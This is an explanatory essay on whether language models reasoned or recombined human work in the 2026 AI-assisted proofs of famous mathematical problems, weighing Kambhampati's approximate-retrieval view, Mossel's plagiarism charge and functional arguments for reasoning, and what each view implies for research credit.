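# Whether Language Models Reason or Recombine Human Work, and What That Means for Research Credit

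## The two questions and the terms they use

Language models are computer programs that predict text, and in 2026 they settled a series of mathematical problems that had resisted specialists for decades. In May a model built by OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, an old belief of Paul Erdős about how often one distance can recur among points in a plane. In September the company published OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), with a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, counted about three famous problems solved per year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with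 AI, and thirteen in 2026, all of them with AI. (The thirteen include a candidate theory in physics.)

Experts disagree about what the models did. Pagel, a mathematician, considers the Riemann proof the clearest demonstration so far of how well these systems reason. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls it amazing but compares it to the brute force a computer used to beat the world chess champion in 1997, and says he had not heard of any new technique or concept in it. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, makes fun of the older sceptical view. "Stochastic parrot" is a label from 2021 for a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them.

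A second disagreement concerns recognition. On the day of the Navier–Stokes announcement, Scientific American reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge were using on a related problem. OpenAI denied all the allegations.

### Making and using a reasoning model

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. Those numbers end up storing much of what was in the text, including mathematical papers, but not as documents that anyone could open. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes the stored material as geometric relationships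 among long lists of numbers, which record how pieces of text resemble and differ from one another. The model has no catalogue of this material, which is a large part of why people can argue about where its output comes from.

In 2022 researchers found that language models gave better answers to simple logic and mathematics problems when the prompt included examples of written-out reasoning, or just an instruction to think step by step. The reasoning a model writes before its answer is called the chain of thought. Each prediction uses the text written so far as input, so the model can work through a long calculation in many small steps instead of one. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first reasoning model, which is a model trained to write a chain of thought without being prompted to.

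Most of that further training rewards correct answers. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program marks each final answer right or wrong, and the training procedure makes the kinds of text that led to right answers more probable. Researchers call this reinforcement learning. It suits mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check whether a proof is correct or code runs. The mark usually depends only on the final answer. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that such training probably gives a model little incentive to write a chain of thought that matches its internal workings.

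A user can ask one model a single question and wait for an answer. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report that OpenAI obtained most of the several hundred results it released in October from a single prompt each. For harder problems, people often run groups of agents, which are copies of a model that can use software tools and pass work to one another. In Pagel's description, the group proposes a strategy, breaks the problem into smaller claims and makes many attempts in parallel; some agents supervise the others and abandon dead ends, while a mathematician frames the question and guides the work. Before the Riemann proof, an Anthropic model had raised a known lower bound in the theory of the Riemann zeta function from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports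 that the model went through 650 unsuccessful ideas and then coordinated about 60 subagents. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents needed 88 hours for Navier–Stokes.

Human readers tire when checking long machine-written proofs, so mathematicians mostly use Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. A small program called the kernel accepts or rejects the proof. Breitner, who wrote one of the alternative checkers, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that users also export the proof and run it through several of these, because two separately written programs are unlikely to share a bug. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Within about a day, volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that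 statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, records their results.

Those checks help establish whether the theorem is true, but not where its ideas came from. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that will "help explain the new ideas in this proof". A Lean check also may not verify the written proof that accompanies it. In a paper that Torres summarises, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one.

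### One lemma with four possible histories

The argument about what models do relies mostly on three terms. Retrieval means reproducing something in the training material, either word for word or in paraphrase. Recombination means joining existing ideas or methods into a result that none of the sources contains. Genuine reasoning means reaching a conclusion through steps that support it and that the system can apply to unfamiliar cases.

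A small lemma, an auxiliary result that a longer proof relies on, illustrates the differences. If more than *n*²/4 pairs among *n* points are linked, then some three of the points are all linked to one another.

The proof assumes that there is no such triangle. Two linked points then have no neighbour in common, so their numbers of links add up to at most *n*. If there are *e* links, adding these sums over all of them gives a total of at most *ne*. A point with *d* links is counted *d* times and contributes *d* each time, so this total equals the sum of *d*² over all the points. The values of *d* add up to 2*e*, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard fact about sums of squares, the sum of *d*² is at least (2*e*)²/*n*. Therefore 4*e*²/*n* ≤ *ne*, which gives *e* ≤ *n*²/4.

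This lemma is more than a century old and appears many times in the training data of any current model. But if it were obscure, and a model printed the two paragraphs above in the middle of a long argument, where would they have come from?

The model may have copied them from a paper in its training material, or the source may have been a paper about matrices, with no points or links in it. The lemma can be restated using a square table with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 everywhere else: if a symmetric table of 0s and 1s, with 0s down the diagonal, contains more than *n*²/2 ones, then its cube has a positive number on the diagonal. Someone who searched the training material for triangles would never find the matrix paper.

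Restating counts as retrieval, but it can be hard work. According to Anthropic, Claude took 11 days to produce a complete Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved, and the result ran to 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Many of those intermediate theorems probably had no written source in that form. Work like this seems to include both restating and reasoning, so a single label for all of it will mislead.

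In a third history, the model produced the lemma by recombining results from two papers. One, on networks, included the remark that two linked points without a common neighbour have at most *n* links in total. The other, on inequalities, included the bound on sums of squares. Neither paper contained *n*²/4. In a fourth history, nobody had thought of adding up link counts across linked pairs, and the model introduced that quantity to solve the problem, so the lemma rests on a new but modest concept.

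The printed lines are identical in all four cases, and Lean would accept them in all four. Citations and the chain of thought do little to distinguish the cases. The papers a model cites need not be the sources of its ideas. When OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of approximate computation, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and that its citations were often irrelevant. Aaronson (2026) quotes her messages in *The Mathocalypse*. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that the chain of thought is not necessarily faithful to what goes on inside the model, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish it in raw form.

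Searching the training material may not show how the model produced the lemma. A match would show that the model could have copied it, but the model might still have derived it afresh. A search that found no match would still have missed the matrix version. The other option is to pick questions whose answers are unlikely to be in the training material. This guards against contamination, which is the presence in that material of a test question, its answer or a close variant. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that the organisers of First Proof, a challenge in February 2026, chose ten research questions with that aim, and that models solved more than half of them. That makes plain copying an unlikely explanation, but it does not distinguish the third history from the fourth.

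Genuine reasoning is possible outside the fourth history too. A system that assembled the lemma might have worked out that the two borrowed facts fit together and why they yield *n*²/4. It might also have imitated the form of proofs in its training material and been right. In principle, the definition lets us tell these apart by changing the problem. If asked how many links force four mutually linked points (more than *n*²/3 will do), a system that followed the steps should be able to adapt them. The original lemma alone doesn't show whether the system could do this.

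Others define reasoning differently. The Quanta Magazine essay defines it as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. The printed proof appears to meet this definition. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, a sceptic interviewed for the essay, suspects that models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI holds that the company's model reasons as a human would. Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, cares less about the word than about whether a system applies an algorithm reliably. Part of the dispute is therefore about the meaning of a word, but experiments can address what happens when the problem changes.

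### Reasoning, understanding and consciousness

People often move from claims about reasoning to claims about understanding and then consciousness, but each step makes a further claim. Understanding a result means grasping why it holds, well enough to explain it, connect it with other knowledge and use it elsewhere. Consciousness means having experiences. Lean's kernel checks 17 million lines correctly by following rules, and nobody supposes that it understands the Riemann hypothesis, so correctness on that scale requires neither understanding nor consciousness.

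The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check step by step, from an intelligible one, which gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, pass on and build upon. Until recently, nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first seeing some of the ideas that made the theorem true, but AI can now produce the first kind of proof without the second. Their later *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* raises the same concern about the Riemann proof, which, as Pagel notes, no human has read. Because this argument is about human understanding, it would hold even if Claude had reasoned flawlessly, and it would no longer apply if someone published a readable version, however the model had found the original.

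The claims that models reason and that they merely recombine human work are both about how models produce their output, and neither depends on whether models are conscious. Whether a model understands a result matters when people ask if it could take responsibility for that result, because defending or correcting a proof requires knowing why it works. Consciousness matters for a narrower argument, that a model might itself deserve praise as a person does, because it is hard to see what praise would be worth to something that experiences nothing.

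### Credit and the second question

Research credit is recognition for a discovery. It includes authorship of the paper, citation by later papers, reputation, and prizes such as the $1 million the Clay Mathematics Institute offers for each Millennium Prize Problem. It also includes priority, the standing of having been first to make a discovery public, for which a few hours can matter. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) records that Buckmaster posted about his and Alpöge's progress a few hours before OpenAI's announcement. Credit is easy to confuse with attribution and accountability. Attribution is stating where an idea or result came from. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty of attribution, which at minimum means explaining which steps required new ideas and which were already well known, and complains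 that OpenAI neglected it. Accountability is being able to defend a result, correct it and bear blame for its faults.

So there are two questions. How did the result come about, and who should receive credit for it?

If someone established that a model had assembled the triangle lemma from two papers, that would be a good reason to cite both. It would not settle whether the credit for joining them belongs to the person who posed the problem, the company that ran the model, or nobody. People do publish papers for joining two known results, so there is credit to assign. If the model had instead reasoned its way to a new concept, somebody would still have to take responsibility for the lemma. A rule that credit goes to whatever did the reasoning would be a claim about credit, which no experiment on a model can establish. Plain copying comes closest to settling both questions at once, because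 credit for the lemma then goes to the author of the source. Even then, a person who noticed that a forgotten lemma was the missing piece of a new proof has contributed something.

A case from January 2026 shows the gap. Ravi Vakil of Stanford and two colleagues, with collaborators then at Google DeepMind, used systems built on the company's Gemini model to prove a result in algebraic geometry. The model's proof of a simple case was clear enough that the mathematicians saw how the general argument should go. They sketched that argument, and the model filled in the details. Vakil knew first-hand what each had done, but he still asked in the interview with Quanta Magazine, "Is it due to us? Is it due to the model?" If he had learned that the model retrieved its proof of the simple case, the source's author would also have had a claim to credit, but he still would not have known how to divide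 the credit among the others.

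## The case that models retrieve and recombine human work

Nobody outside Google can search Gemini's training data to see whether the proof that helped Vakil's team came from an existing paper. Some researchers think that a language model's output always comes, directly or indirectly, from existing human work, because developers train the model almost entirely on such work. They first argued this before language models could do significant mathematics, and their early arguments were about meaning rather than proof.

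### Octopuses, parrots and library catalogues

Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between a form and something outside language, usually what a speaker intends to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering that intention. Because a program trained only to predict text receives only forms, they conclude that it cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

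Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, so it reuses something B said in reply to similar messages: "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has no useful answer. When Bender and Koller put A's question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it answered,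 "You're not going to get away with this!"

A current model would give A sensible advice about the sticks, so the story no longer predicts how models behave. The argument about meaning might still hold, but it applies less to proofs than to advice about a bear attack. A proof's validity depends on whether its lines follow from one another under fixed rules, and Lean's kernel checks this from form alone. Bender and Koller also limit the argument to systems trained only to predict text. They concede that a model trained on Java programs could learn something of what the programs do if the code included unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and if the model's developers had equipped it to interpret them. Rewarding a model for correct answers gives it a comparable signal, so reasoning models seem to fall outside the argument as stated.

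*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) says that language models write by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from their training data, using the probabilities with which forms combine and without reference to meaning. Readers find the result coherent because people look for an intention behind any language they know. The evidence came from experiments in which models no longer appeared to understand once researchers removed accidental cues from a test. "Haphazardly" is hard to defend now that the proof checker Lean has accepted a proof of 17 million lines, though "stitching together" is easier to defend.

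*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans (2025), presents a version of this case that gives the models more credit. It compares them with print, library catalogues and markets. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, which others can act on without knowing the details. A large model condenses an enormous body of text into something that people can question, and it can also rearrange that text. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is indirectly drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. Farrell and his colleagues expect that such a technology could benefit science by revealing connections that no individual had noticed. Their view therefore allows a model to produce discoveries by recombination. They deny that it is an intelligent agent, which would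 examine a changing world, build new models of it and revise them.

Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs*, calls language models "a new form of information retrieval". He also explains how such a system can answer a question that nobody has asked before. The model smooths its estimates of what text comes next by treating contexts that look different as similar if similar text tends to follow them. A new question therefore gets the kind of answer that similar questions got. Shalizi borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun between intelligence, which belongs to a living person, and intellect, which is intelligence stored in shared forms. Inventing the alphabet took intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it can learn it. On this view, models provide access to intellect.

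If that is right, models should do best where examples are common and worst where a situation is rare or new. Farrell and colleagues drew this conclusion in 2025, and Farrell and Shalizi repeated it a year later in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. It is hard to reconcile with the fact that models settled questions in 2026 whose answers nobody had published. This may partly be because Shalizi describes a system fitted to reproduce the distribution of existing text, and mentions only in a footnote that further training can aim at a different distribution, as it does when it rewards correct answers.

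### Approximate retrieval, step by step

Kambhampati's hypothesis takes the further training into account and starts with how models store text. A database keeps each record whole and returns it exactly, whereas a language model rebuilds text word by word from probabilities. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) calls this approximate retrieval. A model that works this way is not guaranteed to reproduce even a text it has seen, and it naturally mixes pieces of different texts. He thinks this mixing produces both the originality people admire in models and the falsehoods they complain about.

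A correct answer by itself is therefore weak evidence of reasoning. Kambhampati gives the example of a job interviewer who asks why manhole covers are round. The first candidates had to work out the answer, but once everyone studied lists of interview questions, a good answer mostly showed that the candidate had studied. A language model's training data contains far more of these lists than any candidate could read. To test whether language models can plan, his group used Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about moving blocks into a required arrangement, and changed only the names of the objects and actions. Conventional planning programs can still easily solve the renamed puzzles.

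*(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) gives the scores out of 600. GPT-4, a language model without reasoning training, solved 210 of the original puzzles and one of the renamed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 587 and 317, and the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1 solved 582 and 256. GPT-4's drop is what we would expect from retrieval. The o1-preview result fits the hypothesis less well. The model lost almost half its successes, which shows that it relied on familiar words, but it still solved more than half of the puzzles without them, so some of its competence carried over to the new names. Both reasoning models are now old.

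The next part of the hypothesis concerns the chain of thought. Kambhampati argues that, given how developers train language models, describing a line of reasoning accurately would be harder for a model than guessing the answer. He therefore suspects that the intermediate text has another function, which he compares to mumbling to jog one's memory. For a task *T*, there may be some additional text *A* such that

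P(the model solves *T* when given *T* and *A*) > P(the model solves *T* when given *T* alone).

This inequality can hold even if *A* is false, irrelevant or unreadable. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that *A* may help by bringing the problem closer to what the model saw in training. In the triangle lemma, for instance, mathematical papers that say "suppose there is no triangle" often go on to say that linked points share no neighbour, so a model that has written the first statement is more likely to write the second. The second then makes a remark about adding up their links more probable. A series of such predictions can produce a valid proof even if the model never worked out what follows from what. In support of this, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, reported that models trained on irrelevant intermediate steps did about as well as models trained on correct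 ones.

Models improve fastest in mathematics and programming, which Kambhampati and colleagues attribute to the automatic checkers that decide which attempts the training rewards. With each round of training, the model needs fewer tries because some of the checker's work is now built into its guesses. They call this "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval", by analogy with compiling a program, which does work once in advance to save time later. The method needs at least one correct attempt to reward, so competence spreads outwards from problems the model can already sometimes solve. Kambhampati calls the limit of this competence the inference horizon, and he thinks Apple researchers encountered it in their 2025 paper *The Illusion of Thinking*.

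This account explains why models have advanced furthest in mathematics and programming, but the opposing account explains it too. A system that was learning to reason would also learn fastest where it got reliable feedback on its errors.

### Mossel's charge of automated plagiarism

Kambhampati is mainly interested in the mechanism, while the mathematician Elchanan Mossel is interested in what it would mean for people whose work goes into a model. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (Mossel, 2026) describes two narratives. In the first, models reason from an enormous amount of public material to new science. They would then deserve to be discussed as discoverers, and published papers would be their raw material, much as natural phenomena are for scientists. In the second, models reproduce and recombine other people's work and output it as their own, which in science is plagiarism. Mossel calls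 this automated plagiarism because it results from how models generate text and doesn't require a dishonest researcher. A model has no record of its sources, and if a user asks for references afterwards, it often invents some.

Mossel grants that models sometimes cite their sources correctly and are usually careful not to claim a discovery. But he thinks this caution makes matters worse. A researcher asks whether a result is known, the model replies that it found nothing in a search, and the researcher declares the result new. The misattribution, he says, is "laundered through the user". This could easily happen with the matrix version of the triangle lemma, and the researcher would publish in good faith.

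Mossel argues that nobody can currently decide between the narratives, and names four pitfalls. Outsiders cannot search the training data to see whether a finding is new, and even if they could, they might miss the same idea worded differently or written in another language. Companies keep updating their models, so the team that made a discovery may be unable to repeat it. Reports usually leave out the conversation with the model, which hides how much the researcher contributed through prompts. They also leave out failed attempts and rarely estimate what the same people could have done with the same resources without AI.

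Kambhampati had made a similar point about prompts, comparing some demonstrations of reasoning to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues. If a person who knows the answer keeps prompting a model until it produces that answer, he wrote, both credit and blame belong to the person. This explanation is weaker for an open problem, where nobody knows the answer, although an expert can still recognise which attempts look promising.

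Mossel's remedy is disclosure. For a discovery credited to an AI system to count as scientifically valid, he wants four things to be public:

- the exact code used to train the model;
- the full training data, indexed and searchable;
- the model itself, meaning its architecture and internal numbers;
- the complete log of prompts and responses that led to the discovery.

He considers the training data the most important of these and the log the easiest to provide. He says no major commercial model comes with its training data except IBM's Granite family, for which IBM has released the first three items.

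The demand is reasonable, but the argument for it has gaps. Mossel cites experiments in which researchers extracted passages of training text from models word for word, and he expects the same to happen with ideas. It may well, but the experiments do not show this. His test is also too coarse. He treats an output as evidence of plagiarism if someone can point to a near-duplicate in the training data, and as evidence of reasoning if nobody can. A lemma assembled from two papers has no near-duplicate, so it would pass as reasoning, although Mossel's plagiarism narrative explicitly includes recombination. Even full access to the training data would not settle this case, which is the one people mostly argue about. Some of what a model retrieves also belongs to nobody. Mossel accepts that common knowledge needs no credit, which would cover the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality in the lemma but perhaps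 not the idea of applying it there.

### Results for which nobody has found a source

Retrieval is a good explanation when a supposedly new result turns out to be in an old paper, and it fits the missing attributions that Huiberts complained of in OpenAI's work. It is a poor explanation of the Riemann proof, if retrieval means copying the whole result, because a complete proof would have had to be in the training material without any specialist knowing about it. That could conceivably happen once, with an obscure problem, but hardly with all thirteen of the famous problems on Pagel's list. Kambhampati does not suggest that it did. He told Quanta Magazine that "we are in wondrous times" when asked about the unit distance result, and he disputes the explanations people give for such successes.

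So the defensible claim is that the pieces have sources, even if the whole does not. Mossel cites the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim must be one that evidence could refute, and concludes that claims of reasoning currently fail this test. But the test is at least as hard for his own side to pass. A single old paper could refute the claim that a proof contains a previously unpublished idea, and mathematicians can look for that paper without access to anyone's training data. No search can refute the claim that a source exists somewhere in closed data.

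Opening the training data would let researchers test some claims about sources. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) examines the word "wait", which reasoning models often write just before they appear to correct themselves. In OLMo-3, a model whose training stages researchers can inspect, the word occurred at most 0.04 times per thousand tokens (words or word fragments) in the first stage of training. After a middle stage that included written-out reasoning, the rate was 4.03. This suggests that the model learned the habit from examples, though the comparison traces it only to a stage of training, not to particular documents. Farrell and Shalizi point to influence functions, a finer method that estimates how much each training document contributed to an output. But influence functions would not always identify a source. A textbook chapter on inequalities might strongly influence the proof of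 the triangle lemma without containing the idea that makes the proof work.

The claim that models rely on approximate retrieval is easier to test than the claim that a source exists, because it predicts behaviour. A model that relies on approximate retrieval should do worse when familiar names are removed or problems get longer. Kambhampati and colleagues give the example of multiplication, where a model trained on numbers of one length soon makes poor guesses about longer ones, while a system that had learned the procedure could keep going. But if a newer model passes these tests, one can still say that training has compiled more reasoning into retrieval and moved the inference horizon further out. Unless someone states in advance where the horizon lies, no success would count against the hypothesis. In 2025, Kambhampati and colleagues wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether reasoning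 models go beyond approximate retrieval.

### Whether assembling a proof is still retrieval

Critics of the position reply that fitting the pieces together is harder than finding them. Each step in a proof must follow from earlier ones, and one bad step can ruin everything after it. If a model guessed each step correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of getting a thousand steps right in a row would be 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000, so something other than luck has to make the pieces fit.

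Kambhampati answers that a checker often does this. If a program tests every step and the model tries again after each mistake, the same thousand steps take about 1,010 attempts on average. He and Melanie Mitchell both told Quanta Magazine that the best systems work partly because ordinary software guides and verifies their output. On this view, the model supplies plausible guesses and the checker ensures that the proof is sound.

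But a checker only establishes that a step is valid, and most valid steps lead nowhere. If a proof involves ten choices, each with 20 valid options and only one that helps, there are about ten trillion routes. The Anthropic model that improved the bound on the zeta function went through 650 failed ideas, a tiny number compared with ten trillion, so something had already narrowed the choice. A defender of approximate retrieval would say that the model drew on its memory of similar proofs in which similar choices had worked. This is probably the most plausible version of the hypothesis, and it does not need a source that contains the result. But it requires retrieval to do much more than find text, since the model must recognise which old choice resembles a new one in the respects that matter.

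The appeal to checkers also doesn't cover every case. When Quanta Magazine asked Sébastien Bubeck whether outside tools such as Lean had helped to produce the unit distance proof, he dismissed the idea because humans do not use Lean when they reason. If he is right, the model had to avoid bad steps by itself. Kambhampati could respond that checkers were used earlier, during training. But if training has taught a model to reject steps that do not fit, and it can do so on a problem that no one has solved, it is unclear what "retrieval" still excludes. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning*, a 2026 paper, makes the claim in its title while granting that models lack understanding in the demanding sense of having mental states.

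Kambhampati and colleagues come close to conceding this. They say their account agrees with a dictum attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that intelligence means moving the testing part of generate-and-test into the generating part. By that standard, a model that has learned to do much of a checker's work has become more intelligent. Their remaining reason for calling the result retrieval is that the skill fails when problems become longer or less familiar.

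## The case that models reason

Kambhampati's remaining objection is about performance. People who think that models reason can accept that standard because they usually define reasoning by performance too. On the functional view, a system reasons if it reliably connects steps to reach sound conclusions on unfamiliar problems, whatever it is made of. Requiring reliability excludes lucky guesses, and requiring unfamiliar problems excludes recitation. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes memorising, which means replaying learned patterns when a similar input arrives, from reasoning, which means applying general rules to problems that did not appear in training.

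A copied proof of the triangle lemma would meet Quanta Magazine's definition of reasoning, since its steps follow logically from each other. To meet the functional definition, the model would also have to prove similar lemmas, including the version with four mutually linked points.

On the other hand, nobody has to know how the model does it. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, points out that anyone can now train a network to beat a grandmaster at chess, though no human can explain its insight into the game by looking at the numbers inside it. Under the definition David Hilbert gave about a century ago, a proof is a sequence of statements in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones, so a valid sequence is a proof whoever or whatever wrote it. But reasoning is a process, so a valid proof is only evidence that its author reasoned.

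### Turing's reply to Lady Lovelace

In the nineteenth century Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, "has no pretensions to originate anything". She said it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Later critics turned this into an objection to thinking machines. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied that the evidence available to Lovelace gave her no reason to believe a machine could think for itself, but that the Analytical Engine might have had the capacity anyway. It was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could imitate any digital machine that did think for itself.

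Some people make the stronger objection that a machine can never do anything new. Turing doubted that people could pass this test, since nobody can be certain that their original work did not grow out of what they were taught. He also rejected the claim that a machine can never surprise us. Machines often surprised him, he wrote, because his hasty predictions of what they would do were wrong. He thought the claim rested on the false assumption that a mind that learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it, in which case there would be no merit in working out consequences.

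This last reply matters most for mathematics. Long-accepted axioms imply that the unit distance conjecture is false, but nobody knew this until May 2026. A critic who says that a model only draws out what was implicit in its training material is therefore describing what every mathematician does with axioms. Turing's reply does not answer the stronger objection that the model borrowed the intermediate ideas.

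Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive argument for his view. He compared minds to atomic piles. In most minds, an idea from outside sets off fewer than one further idea on average, and the effect dies away, but in a few it sets off a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be like those few, and thought only an experiment would really support his view.

### The argument from unfamiliar problems

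The current argument relies on results that Turing did not have. It runs as follows:

1. Models have repeatedly produced long, valid proofs of statements that nobody had proved before.
2. A system that does this must be looking the proofs up, hitting on them by luck, or choosing steps because they fit the problem.
3. It cannot be looking them up, because no stored collection contains them.
4. Luck is not a credible explanation, because one bad step ruins a proof and most valid steps lead nowhere.
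5. So the models choose steps because they fit the problem, which on the functional view is reasoning.

A count of possible proofs supports the third premise. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) used an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. He assumed, arbitrarily, as he admitted, that 10^15 of them make sense. A text of 100 such sentences, about as long as a short proof, can take (10^15)^100 = 10^1,500 forms. Even if only one in 10^1,000 of these texts proves anything, there are still 10^500 proofs.

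A model could not store all these proofs in a table. Picking out one text among 10^1,500 takes about 5,000 bits. A model with a trillion internal numbers of 16 bits each has 16 trillion bits, enough for about three billion such texts if it stored nothing else. That is fewer than one in 10^490 of the proofs. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the same point with a multiplication table, which stops at 12 × 12 and so cannot give 13 × 12. A system that keeps answering beyond the end of any table it could contain must have some procedure for producing answers.

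The count rules out a complete table, but a modest table could still cover many of the questions people ask, because they mostly ask about things that others have written about. It could not cover open problems, because nobody had an answer to put in it. The count also does not rule out approximate retrieval, which does not need to have stored a text whole. Kambhampati could reject the second premise and add another possibility, that a model chooses steps because they resemble steps that worked elsewhere. A defender of reasoning would reply that if the model keeps choosing the right step this way when names, lengths and settings change, then it is choosing steps because they fit. The disagreement is then about how far the skill extends, which experiments can measure.

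Luck deserves more attention as a possible explanation for a model's results. The mathematician Timothy Gowers first heard of the unit distance result from OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, misunderstood him to mean that a model had proved the conjecture, and spent the evening adjusting his view of the world. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), he recalls his relief on learning that the model had found a counterexample instead. He could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and eventually getting lucky, though he does not say that this is what happened.

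Gowers suggests measuring how much luck a proof would need by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it, coded as briefly as possible. If the hints take *k* bits and the reconstruction takes time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*, because someone without the hints could try all 2^*k* possibilities. With 20 bits there are about a million, which a computer might work through. With 100 bits there are about 10^30, far too many to try. Gowers's impression is that the hints for the unit distance result would be fairly short, and that those for a celebrated earlier proof about distances between points would be quite a bit longer. So trial and error may explain more of this success than the fourth premise allows. But someone still has to work out what follows from each hint, and Gowers's measure assumes an expert does that. He also saw no obvious sign in the model's chain of thought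 that it searched much less efficiently than people do.

The first premise has a hidden problem with reliability. Melanie Matchett Wood, another contributor to the *Remarks*, warns that the result does not show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. A low success rate on open problems would prove little, since mathematicians fail at most of them too. The share of a model's finished proofs that are correct would be more informative, because a system that cannot tell its good arguments from its bad ones is not reliable in the sense the functional view requires.

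### What Bubeck and Shankar claim

Bubeck told Quanta Magazine, "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would." He works on OpenAI's technical staff and promotes its reasoning models to scientists, so his employer benefits if people believe him. He had argued more fully that the models reason in April 2026, on the OpenAI Podcast episode *What happens now that AI is good at math?*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, he said that a proof can require consistent reasoning over days or years and that a single mistake invalidates it, so anything that can produce one must be able to find and fix its own errors. OpenAI (2026) made a similar argument when it announced the unit distance result. It added that the model was general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics and no added structure for searching through proof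 strategies, which makes it harder to credit outside software.

Bubeck also believes that models are moving from recombining existing knowledge to producing new mathematics. He has been wrong about this before. OpenAI's models at first found solutions to ten Erdős problems listed as open mostly by searching the literature, but many people took his post about it to mean that the company had new proofs. He said that by April the models had produced more than ten new solutions worth publishing. He leaves open whether scientific progress is ever more than clever recombination with a little reasoning.

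In these interviews he does not claim that models understand mathematics or have experiences. But his phrase "like a human would" goes beyond the functional view, because it is about how the model works. His evidence for that claim is weaker. He told Quanta Magazine that anyone could look at the chain of thought, but what OpenAI released was a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model.

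Arul Shankar, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, is one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*. He concludes that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas, and then carrying them out to fruition". He bases this partly on the chain of thought, in which the model went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics and, when it reached the crucial one, worked methodically towards the proof. It put most of its effort into looking for a counterexample, though most experts believed the conjecture. Shankar infers that the model has some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a tendency to attempt constructions.

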